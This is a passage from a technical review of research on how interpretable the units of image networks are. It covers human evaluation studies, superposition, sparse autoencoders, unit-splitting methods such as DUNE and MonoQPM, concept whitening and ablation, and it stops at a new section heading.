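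About 440 people took part, and the analysis uses roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The table gives the median scores, with localizability out of 100.

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S (labelled images) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
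| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The networks ranked similarly on all three measures, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.84. Since pointing and describing are very different tasks, this suggests that both measure a real property of the networks.

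People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for localizability and agreement and the second lowest for plausibility. So people can think they understand a network's directions and be wrong, which is a problem for any assessment that relies on researchers looking at images and judging whether they understand a unit.

The gap between ViT-B and the foundation models is less certain than it looks in the table. ViT-B is the only network of its size that learned from labelled images, so the gap could come from the labels or from something else about that network. The smaller ViT-S is less than a point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability. The directions were also selected for how much they matter in classifying ImageNet images, which may favour networks trained to sort photographs into categories.

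The result also depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with another method, HSIC, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell behind both CLIP and DINOv3. The rankings under the two methods correlated at 0.71, which isn't statistically significant with six networks. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom, so the evidence is stronger against those two than against foundation models in general.

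Clicks might also reflect something other than understanding. Photographs usually have a main object near the centre, and directions that matter for classification often respond to it. A person who didn't understand a direction could still do well by clicking on that object, and this would raise some networks' scores more than others'. The same control with uninformative examples could measure this effect too.

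The sparse autoencoders are a smaller concern. They reproduce between 71 and 90 per cent of the variation in the networks' values, but they reproduce SigLIP best, and it is one of the least clear networks. Training a second autoencoder from a different random start recovered only 50 to 84 per cent of the directions, but analysing only those directions changed no network's localizability by more than about three points. The scores still describe directions that the autoencoders found, so they don't measure how clear the transformers' own units are.

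### Is clarity independent of capability?

Colin and colleagues also compared the scores with how well the networks perform other tasks, and found no significant correlation.

| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Outlining objects and regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping regions of the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

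They conclude that clarity and capability are largely independent, so networks with more of one don't tend to have more or less of the other. But with only six networks, even a strong correlation can fail to be significant. It must be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and even the correlation of −0.77 between outlining and plausibility doesn't reach this.

With only six networks, the correlation of −0.60 is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.95 to 0.41, which includes both a nearly perfect trade-off and a moderate benefit. If the true correlation were −0.5, as in the study of 835 networks, a study of six would have only about a one-in-six chance of producing a significant result. Raising that chance to four in five would take around 30 networks.

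All six correlations for classifying and outlining are negative. They aren't separate evidence, because they come from the same networks and the measures of clarity are related. Still, they agree with the negative correlation that Zimmermann and colleagues found with a different task and far more networks. A moderate trade-off seems more likely to me than complete independence, although the forced-choice scores in the larger study also have problems. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks give them little statistical power, but they draw a stronger conclusion than so few networks can support.

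The most accurate of the 835 networks tended to have less clear units, and neither study supports the idea that greater accuracy makes units clearer.

### Small regions and broad categories

Two properties did correlate strongly with clarity in the study of six transformers. One is locality, meaning how far a direction's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. The researchers measured it with a formula for a heatmap $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ pixels:

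$$H(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_1 / \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here $\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_1$ is the sum of the values and $\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels, $H$ is 0 if all four are equally hot, 0.59 if two are equally hot and the other two are zero, and 1 if only one is above zero.

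Networks with more local directions were clearer, with correlations of 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. This makes sense because you know what to look at when a heatmap highlights one wheel, but when it covers half a street, you have to guess what the highlighted parts have in common.

The way clicks are scored doesn't explain this result. If half the pixels are below average, random clicks score 0.5 on average, but if the heat is concentrated in one spot and 80 per cent of pixels are below average, they score only 0.35. The scoring therefore puts local directions at a slight disadvantage. But the measure of locality, the click scores and the regions used to judge plausibility all depend on the same heatmaps, so errors in the heatmaps could affect all of them. Agreement is scored without heatmaps, and its correlation with locality is the weakest of the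 three and only just significant.

This finding also conflicts with an earlier result from Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no reliable relationship between whether a unit's activation map has a clear peak and how easily people can predict the unit. Both findings could be right, since one concerns single units and the other concerns averages over whole networks. The forced-choice task also doesn't require people to know where a unit responds, and locality may matter more for pointing at a concept than for recognising an image that contains it.

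The other property is agreement with people about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or grass. On THINGS, a collection of human similarity judgements, networks that agreed more with people also had clearer directions, with correlations of about 0.85. The tendency was the same in a second collection, but it was not significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly look, was not significantly related to clarity.

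Six networks is a small sample, as it was for capability. The researchers calculated over 30 correlations, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance even if nothing were related. The correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility is too strong to dismiss as chance, but those for broad categories could be. Colin and colleagues suggest training networks to have local directions. They point to DINOv3, which was trained with an objective that encourages such directions and scored much better than DINOv2. Training networks this way would be a promising test, although CLIP reached the same localizability as DINOv3 without such an objective.

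### Rebuilding an image with sliders

In generative models, people can change a variable and see what happens to the image. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used this to test whether factor disentanglement scores correspond to human understanding. A person sees a target image and an image produced by the model, with one slider for each of the model's variables. They move the sliders until the two images match closely enough. This is quick if they know that one slider controls size and another controls rotation, but it takes trial and error if every slider changes everything.

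The researchers used two artificial datasets with five known factors each. One contains simple figures that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. The other contains curves, each made by adding a straight line to a wave. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a model whose variables were the true factors. Fifteen people per dataset tried all three models and could skip a target after 30 seconds.

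| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Targets rebuilt | Difficulty (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes | autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes | variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes | true factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | true factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both datasets, ranking the models by DCI score gave the same order as ranking them by people's success. This shows that the score can separate very tangled models from very clear ones. But each dataset had only three models, one of them perfect by construction, so the result doesn't show that a model with a score of 0.5 is easier to understand than one with 0.4.

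The two variational autoencoders have the same DCI score, 0.40, but people found the one for shapes almost as hard as the ordinary autoencoder, and the one for curves about as easy as the true factors. In the model for shapes, two sliders moved the shape diagonally instead of across and up. Together they could still move the shape to any position, but one participant found this confusing. The lamp and wheel units turned by 45 degrees are mixed in a similar way, but here a person had to use the mixed variables. In the model for curves, separate sliders controlled the line's slope and height, and a participant identified them quickly.

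Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler task, in which people saw an image and guessed whether one variable was low, medium or high, using example images as a guide. The task didn't reliably separate the models. For curves, people were right 81 per cent of the time with the ordinary autoencoder, but only 65 per cent with the true factors. Participants who described their thinking aloud said that they matched pictures without trying to work out what the variable meant, so a high score didn't require understanding, as with elimination in the forced-choice task. Some true factors were also hard to judge from still images, because a shape turned by almost a full circle looks the same as one that hasn't turned.

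The slider task also works when nobody knows the true factors. On handwritten digits, people rebuilt 38 per cent of the targets with an ordinary autoencoder and 40 per cent with a variational one, each using five variables. They rebuilt 62 per cent with a model trained to make its variables statistically independent, and 73 per cent with a version that also had a separate control for choosing the digit. In a smaller study, participants gave that version's sliders similar names, such as "rotation" and "thickness", without consulting each other.

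With ten variables, people still rebuilt 71 per cent of the targets using the version with the digit control, compared with 35 per cent using the ordinary autoencoder. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers excluded anyone who rebuilt no digits. They kept 88 per cent of the participants who used the version with the digit control, but only 42 per cent of those who used the autoencoder.

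## Can mixed concepts be separated without losing accuracy?

Researchers can split a network's mixed units into clearer parts without changing any of its outputs, but the network still computes with the mixed units. Methods that replace the units with a cleaner representation usually reduce accuracy by a few points. Most of this work assumes that each concept has its own direction in a layer's representation, and that this direction need not match any single unit.

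### Three concepts in two units

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can store more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks do this. One network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. A feature here is any property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

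The best arrangement of three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose a layer with two units represents lamps, wheels and stripes this way. To read a concept, the network measures how far the layer's values point in that concept's direction and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Image shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for lamp | Reading for wheel | Reading for stripes |
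| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a lamp | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a wheel | −0.97 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| stripes | 0.26 | −0.97 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a lamp and a wheel | −0.26 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect if the image shows one concept. With two, the network still identifies both, but at half strength. With all three, the values cancel and the layer's output is the same as for an empty image. If each concept appears independently in 5 per cent of images, two or more appear together in only 0.7 per cent, so overlap rarely affects the readings. If each appears in half the images, overlap affects the readings in half of them.

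Both units are polysemantic. Unit 1 rises for lamps and stripes and falls for wheels, while unit 2 rises for lamps and wheels and falls for stripes. Turning the triangle can't separate the concepts. A unit ignores a concept only if the concept's direction is at right angles to the unit, and in two dimensions any two such directions are either the same or opposite. No two corners of the triangle are in the same or opposite directions, so every possible unit responds to at least two of the three concepts. The lamp and wheel units that were turned by 45 degrees, however, can be turned back so that each responds to only one concept.

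Elhage and colleagues also measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. If $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same direction with length one, the feature's dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

For the triangle, this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two-thirds, so the three concepts share the two dimensions equally. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1.

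The small networks tended to represent features that occur together as directions at right angles, and features that never occur together as opposite directions. If image networks do the same, a unit will tend to mix concepts that appear in different kinds of pictures, which may be why the mixtures look arbitrary to people.

It is much less certain that superposition explains the polysemantic units of real networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalise from their models. They expect a large enough network would give each feature its own unit. But in the study of nine image networks, people found the units of larger networks no clearer. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a larger network may also store more features.

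### Random directions and well-chosen ones

The rotation experiment found fewer concepts along random directions than along the units. This is consistent with concepts lying in directions other than the units, because a random direction is very unlikely to be a concept's direction. In a layer with 256 units, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/16, so a random direction overlaps slightly with nearly every concept's direction. Even if the layer stored a million concepts, the chance that a random direction would come within 60 degrees of any of their directions would be below one in a billion.

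The units represent concepts more clearly than random directions do because, after most layers, the network replaces negative values with zero in each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues call a set of directions singled out in this way a privileged basis, and they argue that it makes features more likely to line up with the units. Without such a step, the next layer's weights could compensate for any rotation of the layer's output, so there would be no reason to expect the units to be clearer than other directions.

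A shortage of units pushes features to share them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes the result as a mismatch between the axes the architecture fixes and the directions training selects. It suggests that rare features may be suited to overlapping directions, while frequent ones may need directions with less overlap. You would therefore expect random directions to represent concepts least clearly, units more clearly, and the concepts' own directions most clearly, provided you can find them.

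### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions. Researchers train it on the representations of one layer, while the original network stays fixed. If the layer has $d$ units, the autoencoder has $\omega$ new variables, usually several times as many. For a representation $\mathbf{v}$, the encoder computes

$$\phi(\mathbf{v}) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top(\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{b})\big)$$

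The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset. Each column of $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one new variable and produces a weighted sum of the original units. The TopK rule keeps the $K$ largest sums and sets the rest to zero, so at most $K$ variables are active at once. The decoder then rebuilds the representation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = W_{\text{dec}}^\top\,\phi(\mathbf{v}) + \mathbf{b}$$

Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned direction, and the rebuilt representation adds up the directions of the active variables in proportion to their values. Training adjusts both sets of weights and the offset to reduce the squared error:

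$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{v}) = \lVert \mathbf{v} - \hat{\mathbf{v}} \rVert_2^2$$

The simplest version replaces the TopK rule with one that sets only negative sums to zero. It also needs a penalty, $\lambda \lVert \phi(\mathbf{v}) \rVert_1$, that grows with the variables' values, because nothing else would keep most of them inactive.

In the two-unit layer, suppose the autoencoder has learned the directions of lamps, wheels and stripes and uses them in both encoder and decoder. For a lamp, the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With $K = 1$, the rule keeps only the 1, and the decoder rebuilds the representation exactly. For a lamp and a wheel together, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. With $K = 1$, the rule drops one of the two concepts, and the squared error is 75 per cent of the representation's squared length. With $K = 2$, it keeps both, but the rebuilt representation is half as long as the original,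 so the squared error is 25 per cent.

Researchers usually report this loss as $R^2$, which is 100 per cent for an exact reconstruction and zero for one that always returns the average. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on CLIP and obtained an $R^2$ of 31.3 per cent with one active variable, 66.8 per cent with 20 and 74.9 per cent with 50. Allowing fewer active variables made the variables clearer overall, so the researchers chose 20 as a compromise.

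If you feed the reconstruction to the rest of the network, it doesn't receive whatever the autoencoder lost. Adding the difference $\mathbf{v} - \hat{\mathbf{v}}$ back in restores the network's original outputs, but then the learned directions don't explain everything the network uses.

### Are the learned directions clearer?

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used an automated interpretability index to compare units with learned directions. The index is the average similarity between the five images with the highest values for a given unit or direction. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how a trained network represents two images and weights the differences to match human perception.

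The researchers checked LPIPS against the human answers from the nine-network study. For each pair of new photographs, a program used LPIPS to choose the one most similar to any of the unit's nine strongly activating images. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, its choices matched people's with an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agreement was worse in the later layers, so the researchers limited the rest of their analysis to an early layer.

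They then compared the 256 units of this layer, in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with directions from several methods. The clearest directions came from k-means, which groups images with similar representations and uses the centre of each group as a direction. These directions averaged −0.0159 on the index, which has arbitrary units and is higher for clearer directions. A sparse autoencoder averaged −0.0188 at best, and the single units also scored lower than k-means. The researchers also divided the units into a clearer half and a less clear half, and found equally clear directions in both. The less clear units therefore contain recognisable patterns, even though no single unit isolates them.

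This is modest evidence about how people would judge the images. K-means groups images that the layer represents similarly, so it is not very surprising that another network also represents each group's top images similarly. The improvement was largest for similarity in colour alone and smaller for more abstract kinds of similarity. An AUC of 0.71 also means considerable disagreement with human answers.

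In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) had people judge the directions. Their three experiments used the forced-choice task and collected 15,720 responses from 560 participants. Each participant saw either units or directions, in 40 trials. The experiments differed in how the researchers chose the reference images, partly because they suspected that the standard task had a semantic bias.

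The units were 80 from a ResNet-50, spread over 43 layers. To find a direction to compare with each unit, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the unit most and collected the layer's values for them in a matrix $A$. They then approximated it with two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

$$A \approx ZD^\top$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ records how much of each direction an image contains. Because no entry in $D$ or $Z$ can be negative, the directions add up to the image's representation without cancelling one another. The researchers allowed ten directions per unit and used the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

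Participants found the directions significantly easier to interpret than the units, especially in the deepest layers. Colin and colleagues also set the value along a direction or unit to zero and measured how far the network's class score fell. The score fell more when they removed a direction. This is partly expected, because a direction can draw on many units, so removing it can remove more of the representation.

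This is the best direct evidence that learned directions can be clearer to people than units, but the comparison favors the directions. Suppose a unit responds to horses in most of its 300 images and to dogs in the rest. One group of participants would have had to make sense of both, while the other would have seen only the dominant direction, which might be "horse". The second group understood part of the unit better, but didn't have to understand the rest.

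Neither study shows that the concepts were in superposition. Klindt and colleagues found equally clear directions whether they looked for 128, 256 or 512 in a layer of 256 units, and Colin and colleagues looked for ten at a time. Learned directions would also be clearer than units if a layer had no more concepts than units but the concepts' directions didn't line up with individual units.

### Scoring how far a unit keeps to one concept

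An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of variables, too many for people to judge, so Pach and colleagues introduced a monosemanticity score that a program can compute for each one. The score uses a separate network, DINOv2, to measure the similarity of the images that activate a variable.

First, the program rescales the variable's values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Write $\tilde{a}_n$ for the rescaled value on image $n$, and $s_{nm}$ for the cosine similarity between DINOv2's representations of images $n$ and $m$. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two values:

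$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

(The paper prints the number of pairs as the divisor, but the scores near 1 that it reports are possible only if the divisor is the total weight, as here.)

Suppose a variable responds equally to three images and not at all to the others. If all three show parrots and each pair has a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.8. If one image instead shows a ruler that has a similarity of 0.1 to each parrot, the score falls to 0.33.

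Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing workers the 16 images that activated each of two variables most strongly and asking which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the majority answer agreed with the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 93.5 per cent when the two scores were very far apart, but only 55.7 per cent when they differed by less than 0.1, so small differences in the score mean little.

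In every CLIP layer tested, the best original unit scored only 0.01. The best autoencoder variable scored between 0.57 and 0.86 in the narrowest autoencoders, which had as many variables as the layer had units, and 1.00 in the widest. The gap is so large that part of it probably comes from how the score is calculated. CLIP's units take both positive and negative values, and few images are at either extreme. After rescaling, a typical image might have a value of about 0.5, so nearly every pair of images counts toward the score, whatever the unit responds to most. An autoencoder's variable is exactly zero for most images, so only a few pairs count.

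The score of 1.00 for the widest autoencoders is also less impressive than it looks, because a wider autoencoder has more chances to produce one excellent variable. When all variables were counted, scores rose until the autoencoders were four times as wide as the layer, then fell, eventually dropping below those of the narrowest ones. The comparison at equal width supports the method better, since about 90 per cent of the autoencoder's variables scored above the original units, although the rescaling affects this comparison too.

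The gap between original units and sparse autoencoders is smaller when the score uses only the images with a unit's highest values. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) applied such a score, called coherence, to DINOv2 itself. It takes the top 100 images for each unit, finds the place in each image where the unit is most active, and averages the similarity of the network's own representations at those places, giving more weight to stronger responses. The original units scored 36.2 out of 100, and most kinds of sparse autoencoder scored around 50.

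### Splitting a unit without error

Bağcı and colleagues wanted the clarity of an autoencoder without its errors. Their method, DUNE ("disentangling units with no error"), splits a unit into several subunits by dividing up its incoming weights.

If a unit responds to both dogs and violins, different units in the previous layer should be responsible for each response. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, had already used this idea to separate the images that activate mixed units in the second-to-last layer of ResNets. But according to Bağcı and colleagues, PURE doesn't produce subunits that a researcher can inspect or change directly.

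DUNE first collects the places in a large set of images where the unit is most active. For each place, it multiplies the value of each previous-layer unit by the weight connecting it to the unit, which gives its exact contribution. It then groups the places by their patterns of contribution and makes one subunit for each group. If a previous-layer unit contributes clearly more to some groups than to the others, DUNE divides its weight among those groups' subunits. Otherwise it divides the weight equally among all the subunits.

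Suppose a unit receives input from four units that respond to fur, snouts, strings and edges.

| Previous unit | Weight in the original unit | Weight in the "dog" subunit | Weight in the "violin" subunit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fur | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| snouts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| strings | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| edges | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a picture of a dog activates fur, snouts and edges with a value of 1 each, the original unit's value is 4. The "dog" subunit has a value of 3.5 and the "violin" subunit 0.5, which add up to 4. If a picture of a violin activates strings and edges, the "dog" subunit has 0.5 and the "violin" subunit 3.5. The subunits' values add up to the original unit's value for every picture because the weights in each row add up to the original weight. DUNE also divides the unit's constant term among the subunits, and it adds up the subunits' values before the network applies any further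 operation, such as replacing negative values with zero.

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with other methods on the final layer of a DINOv2 network. For the "prediction" column, they chose the single concept that best explained each unit and measured how strongly the concept's presence in new images correlated with the unit's values. Coherence and prediction scores are out of 100.

| Code | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy on ImageNet | $R^2$ |
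| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Simplest sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

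The autoencoders that made the code much clearer lost between 1.4 and 3 percentage points of accuracy. The JumpReLU version lost almost no accuracy, but its variables were less clear than the original units. DUNE had the best scores for clarity and lost no accuracy. But its lead over the Archetypal autoencoder on prediction was about one point, and its results varied by nearly that much between runs.

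Bağcı and colleagues also had three vision-language models compare pairs of units by the images that activated each most strongly, and choose the more coherent set. DUNE's units were chosen in 67 per cent of their comparisons and the original units in 43 per cent. Semi-NMF, an older matrix factorisation method, reached 78 per cent but lowered accuracy by six points.

Dividing each weight at random between two subunits would also give perfect scores in the last two columns, because the subunits would still add up to the original unit. Those scores therefore don't show that DUNE splits units in the right place. Only the scores for clarity test the split, and coherence is a favourable test for DUNE because it uses only strong responses, and DUNE groups a unit's strongest responses. The prediction test covers other responses too. Its score of 34.1 means an average correlation of 0.34, so the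 best single concept accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in a typical subunit's values.

DUNE lets a person see a "dog" part and a "violin" part, but the network's next step still receives only their sum, so the later layers can't separate them any better than before. The rotation experiment likewise changed how clear a layer looks without changing what the network computes.

The subunits are useful for intervening on a model. Bağcı and colleagues used them to remove a concept, such as "cake", from the captions a model wrote for images. At several removal rates, intervening on the subunits preserved more of the captions' other content than intervening on the original units or on autoencoder variables did.

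DUNE has its own drawbacks. Each subunit usually has a nonzero value for every image, often a negative one, whereas an autoencoder describes an image with a few active variables. Because the method handles each unit separately, it can also produce many copies of the same concept. Removing the copies would shorten the code but make it inexact. So far the method works only on layers that compute plain weighted sums, which excludes the attention heads of transformers.

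### Polysemantic units without superposition

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of the field, describes polysemanticity as a way to fit several features into a limited number of units. A shortage of units isn't the only possible cause, since *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports polysemantic units in a design that rules out superposition in its final layer.

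The design, called QPM, assigns each class a few units, typically five, and computes the class's score by adding up their values with equal weight. The final layer can only use whole units, so it can't read a concept from a direction that combines several units in different proportions. But many classes share each unit. If two gull classes and two car classes share a unit, training rewards it for responding to any of the four, so a unit that detects "white wings or wheels" meets the training objective.

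Norrenbrock and colleagues use MonoQPM to split units that mix concepts. For each unit, they take the training images that activate it and record which units in earlier layers are active. They reduce each record to a single number in a way that keeps the classes apart, then look for clusters among these numbers. They choose the number of clusters using a statistical criterion that penalises extra ones. Each cluster becomes a concept, and each class keeps only the concepts that appear in its own images.

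They test whether the result is useful instead of comparing it with human labels. If a unit mixes gulls and cars, a photograph of a gull also raises the scores of some car classes. This rarely changes the top answer, but it matters if the network has to give a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds such sets and uses a separate group of labelled images to guarantee how often they contain the right class. One version adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability passes a cut-off.

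Suppose the cut-off is 0.9, and the network gives a gull a probability of 0.70, a tern 0.15, and 15 car classes 0.01 each. The set must include the gull, the tern and five car classes to reach 0.90. If splitting the unit removes the cars' probability, the gull rises to 0.82 and the tern to 0.18, so those two classes are enough.

A score called fuzziness measures this by adding up how plausible each wrong class still is, so lower is better. The results below are for ResNet-50 and the version of conformal prediction just described. The last column shows a much simpler method, which splits each unit once on average by grouping similar classes.

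| Images | Ordinary network | QPM | MonoQPM | Simple split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 2.05 | 2.75 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| Cars | 1.48 | 1.92 | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| Birds and cars | 3.05 | 3.82 | 2.69 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | 5.49 | 20.46 | 16.45 | 17.03 |

MonoQPM improves on QPM in every row and, by design, leaves the network's top answer unchanged. On the mixed collection, it completely separated birds from cars without labels for which was which. On ImageNet, it found nearly five concepts per unit and included the right class 88 per cent of the time with sets only 66 per cent as large as QPM's.

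The splitting therefore does little harm, but the QPM design greatly worsens results on ImageNet, where even the improved version is about three times as fuzzy as an ordinary network. MonoQPM also did less well on a Swin transformer. It reduced fuzziness on birds from 1.56 to 1.38, but slightly increased it under another version of conformal prediction and made the predicted probabilities worse.

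The test has the clear advantage of counting a useful concept even if people have no word for it. For the same reason, it doesn't measure disentanglement as Bau and colleagues defined it. Norrenbrock and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to black and brown. Under a language-based score, the unit might count as a single concept, "dark", but they would split it if this improved the predictions. Smaller sets are weak evidence that the parts are meaningful to people, because the simple method does almost as well as MonoQPM here even though it groups whole classes instead of looking for concepts they share.

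MonoQPM also explains single photographs in a somewhat circular way. It determines which of a unit's concepts is present by checking which of the unit's classes has the highest score. If that class is gull, the unit's response counts as the gull concept. The concept therefore depends partly on the network's answer and can't serve as independent evidence for it.

### Training units to match labelled concepts

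Another approach is to make the units clear during training. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced a network's batch normalisation layer with a module that lines up its axes with concepts the researchers chose in advance.

The module first decorrelates the units. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the layer's representation and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ its average, it computes $\boldsymbol{\psi} = W(\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$, with $W$ chosen so that every new variable has the same spread and no two are correlated. This is called whitening, and it makes the covariance matrix of $\boldsymbol{\psi}$ the identity matrix $I$. If you then apply a rotation $Q$, the covariance matrix is

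$$QIQ^\top = QQ^\top = I$$

Whitened variables stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so the concept whitening module can use example images of each concept to align one axis with lamps, another with wheels, and so on. Bau and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation lowered AlexNet's count of detectors because it let the axes rotate freely. Concept whitening uses that same freedom to align the axes with concepts.

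Chen and colleagues report that the concept whitening module can go into any layer without hurting predictive performance. That is a weaker guarantee than DUNE's, because two networks with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different images. Concept whitening also produces a new network with clearer axes and doesn't explain the original one.

The method also needs example images for every concept, so it can't find concepts that nobody thought to include. Another limitation is that real concepts often occur together. If beds and lamps have a correlation of 0.5 across a collection, two uncorrelated axes can't both match them exactly, although each axis can still have a correlation of 0.97 with its own concept. If the correlation between the concepts is 0.9, that figure falls to 0.85. Since each concept takes up a whole axis, a layer of 256 units can hold at most 256 concepts, even if the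 network could have stored more in superposition.

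## Do a network's decisions depend on its clear units?

Removing one clear unit from an image classifier usually leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on the few classes for which the unit's concept matters. A unit's disentanglement score can't predict either effect by itself, because it depends only on how the unit's values relate to the images, not on how later layers use those values.

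### A clear unit with almost no weight

The layer directly before a network's output might have one clear unit each for beds, lamps and windows. To compute the score for "bedroom", the network multiplies each unit's value by a weight and adds up the results.

| Unit | Value for this image | Weight for "bedroom" | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| beds | 2 | 1.5 | 3.00 |
| lamps | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
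| windows | 1 | −0.5 | −0.50 |

The lamp unit has the highest value and might outline lamps perfectly, but removing it would only lower the score from 2.53 to 2.50. If its weights for the other classes are just as small, hardly any decision depends on it. Even a unit with large weights doesn't affect the decision if it adds the same amount to every class's score, because the order of the scores stays the same.

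A unit in an earlier layer has no single weight of this kind because it affects the output through many later units. Researchers therefore use ablation. They switch the unit off, usually by setting its value to zero at every position of every image, and test the network again without retraining it. The drop in accuracy measures how much the network depends on the unit.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

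In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. Their measure was class selectivity, which Gale and colleagues later criticised under the name CCMAS. It is the difference between a unit's mean value for its strongest class, $\mu_{max}$, and its mean value for all other classes, $\mu_{-max}$, divided by the sum of the two means. The score ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

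The researchers held one unit at a time at zero and recorded how much the network's error on test images increased. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the error less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing other units.

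Other experiments in the paper suggest that networks that do well on new images don't depend much on any one unit. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as the researchers removed more units. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

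Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network may be misleading. They added that this result might not apply to features such as wheels or textures, because they had measured selectivity only for classes.

### Damage to particular classes

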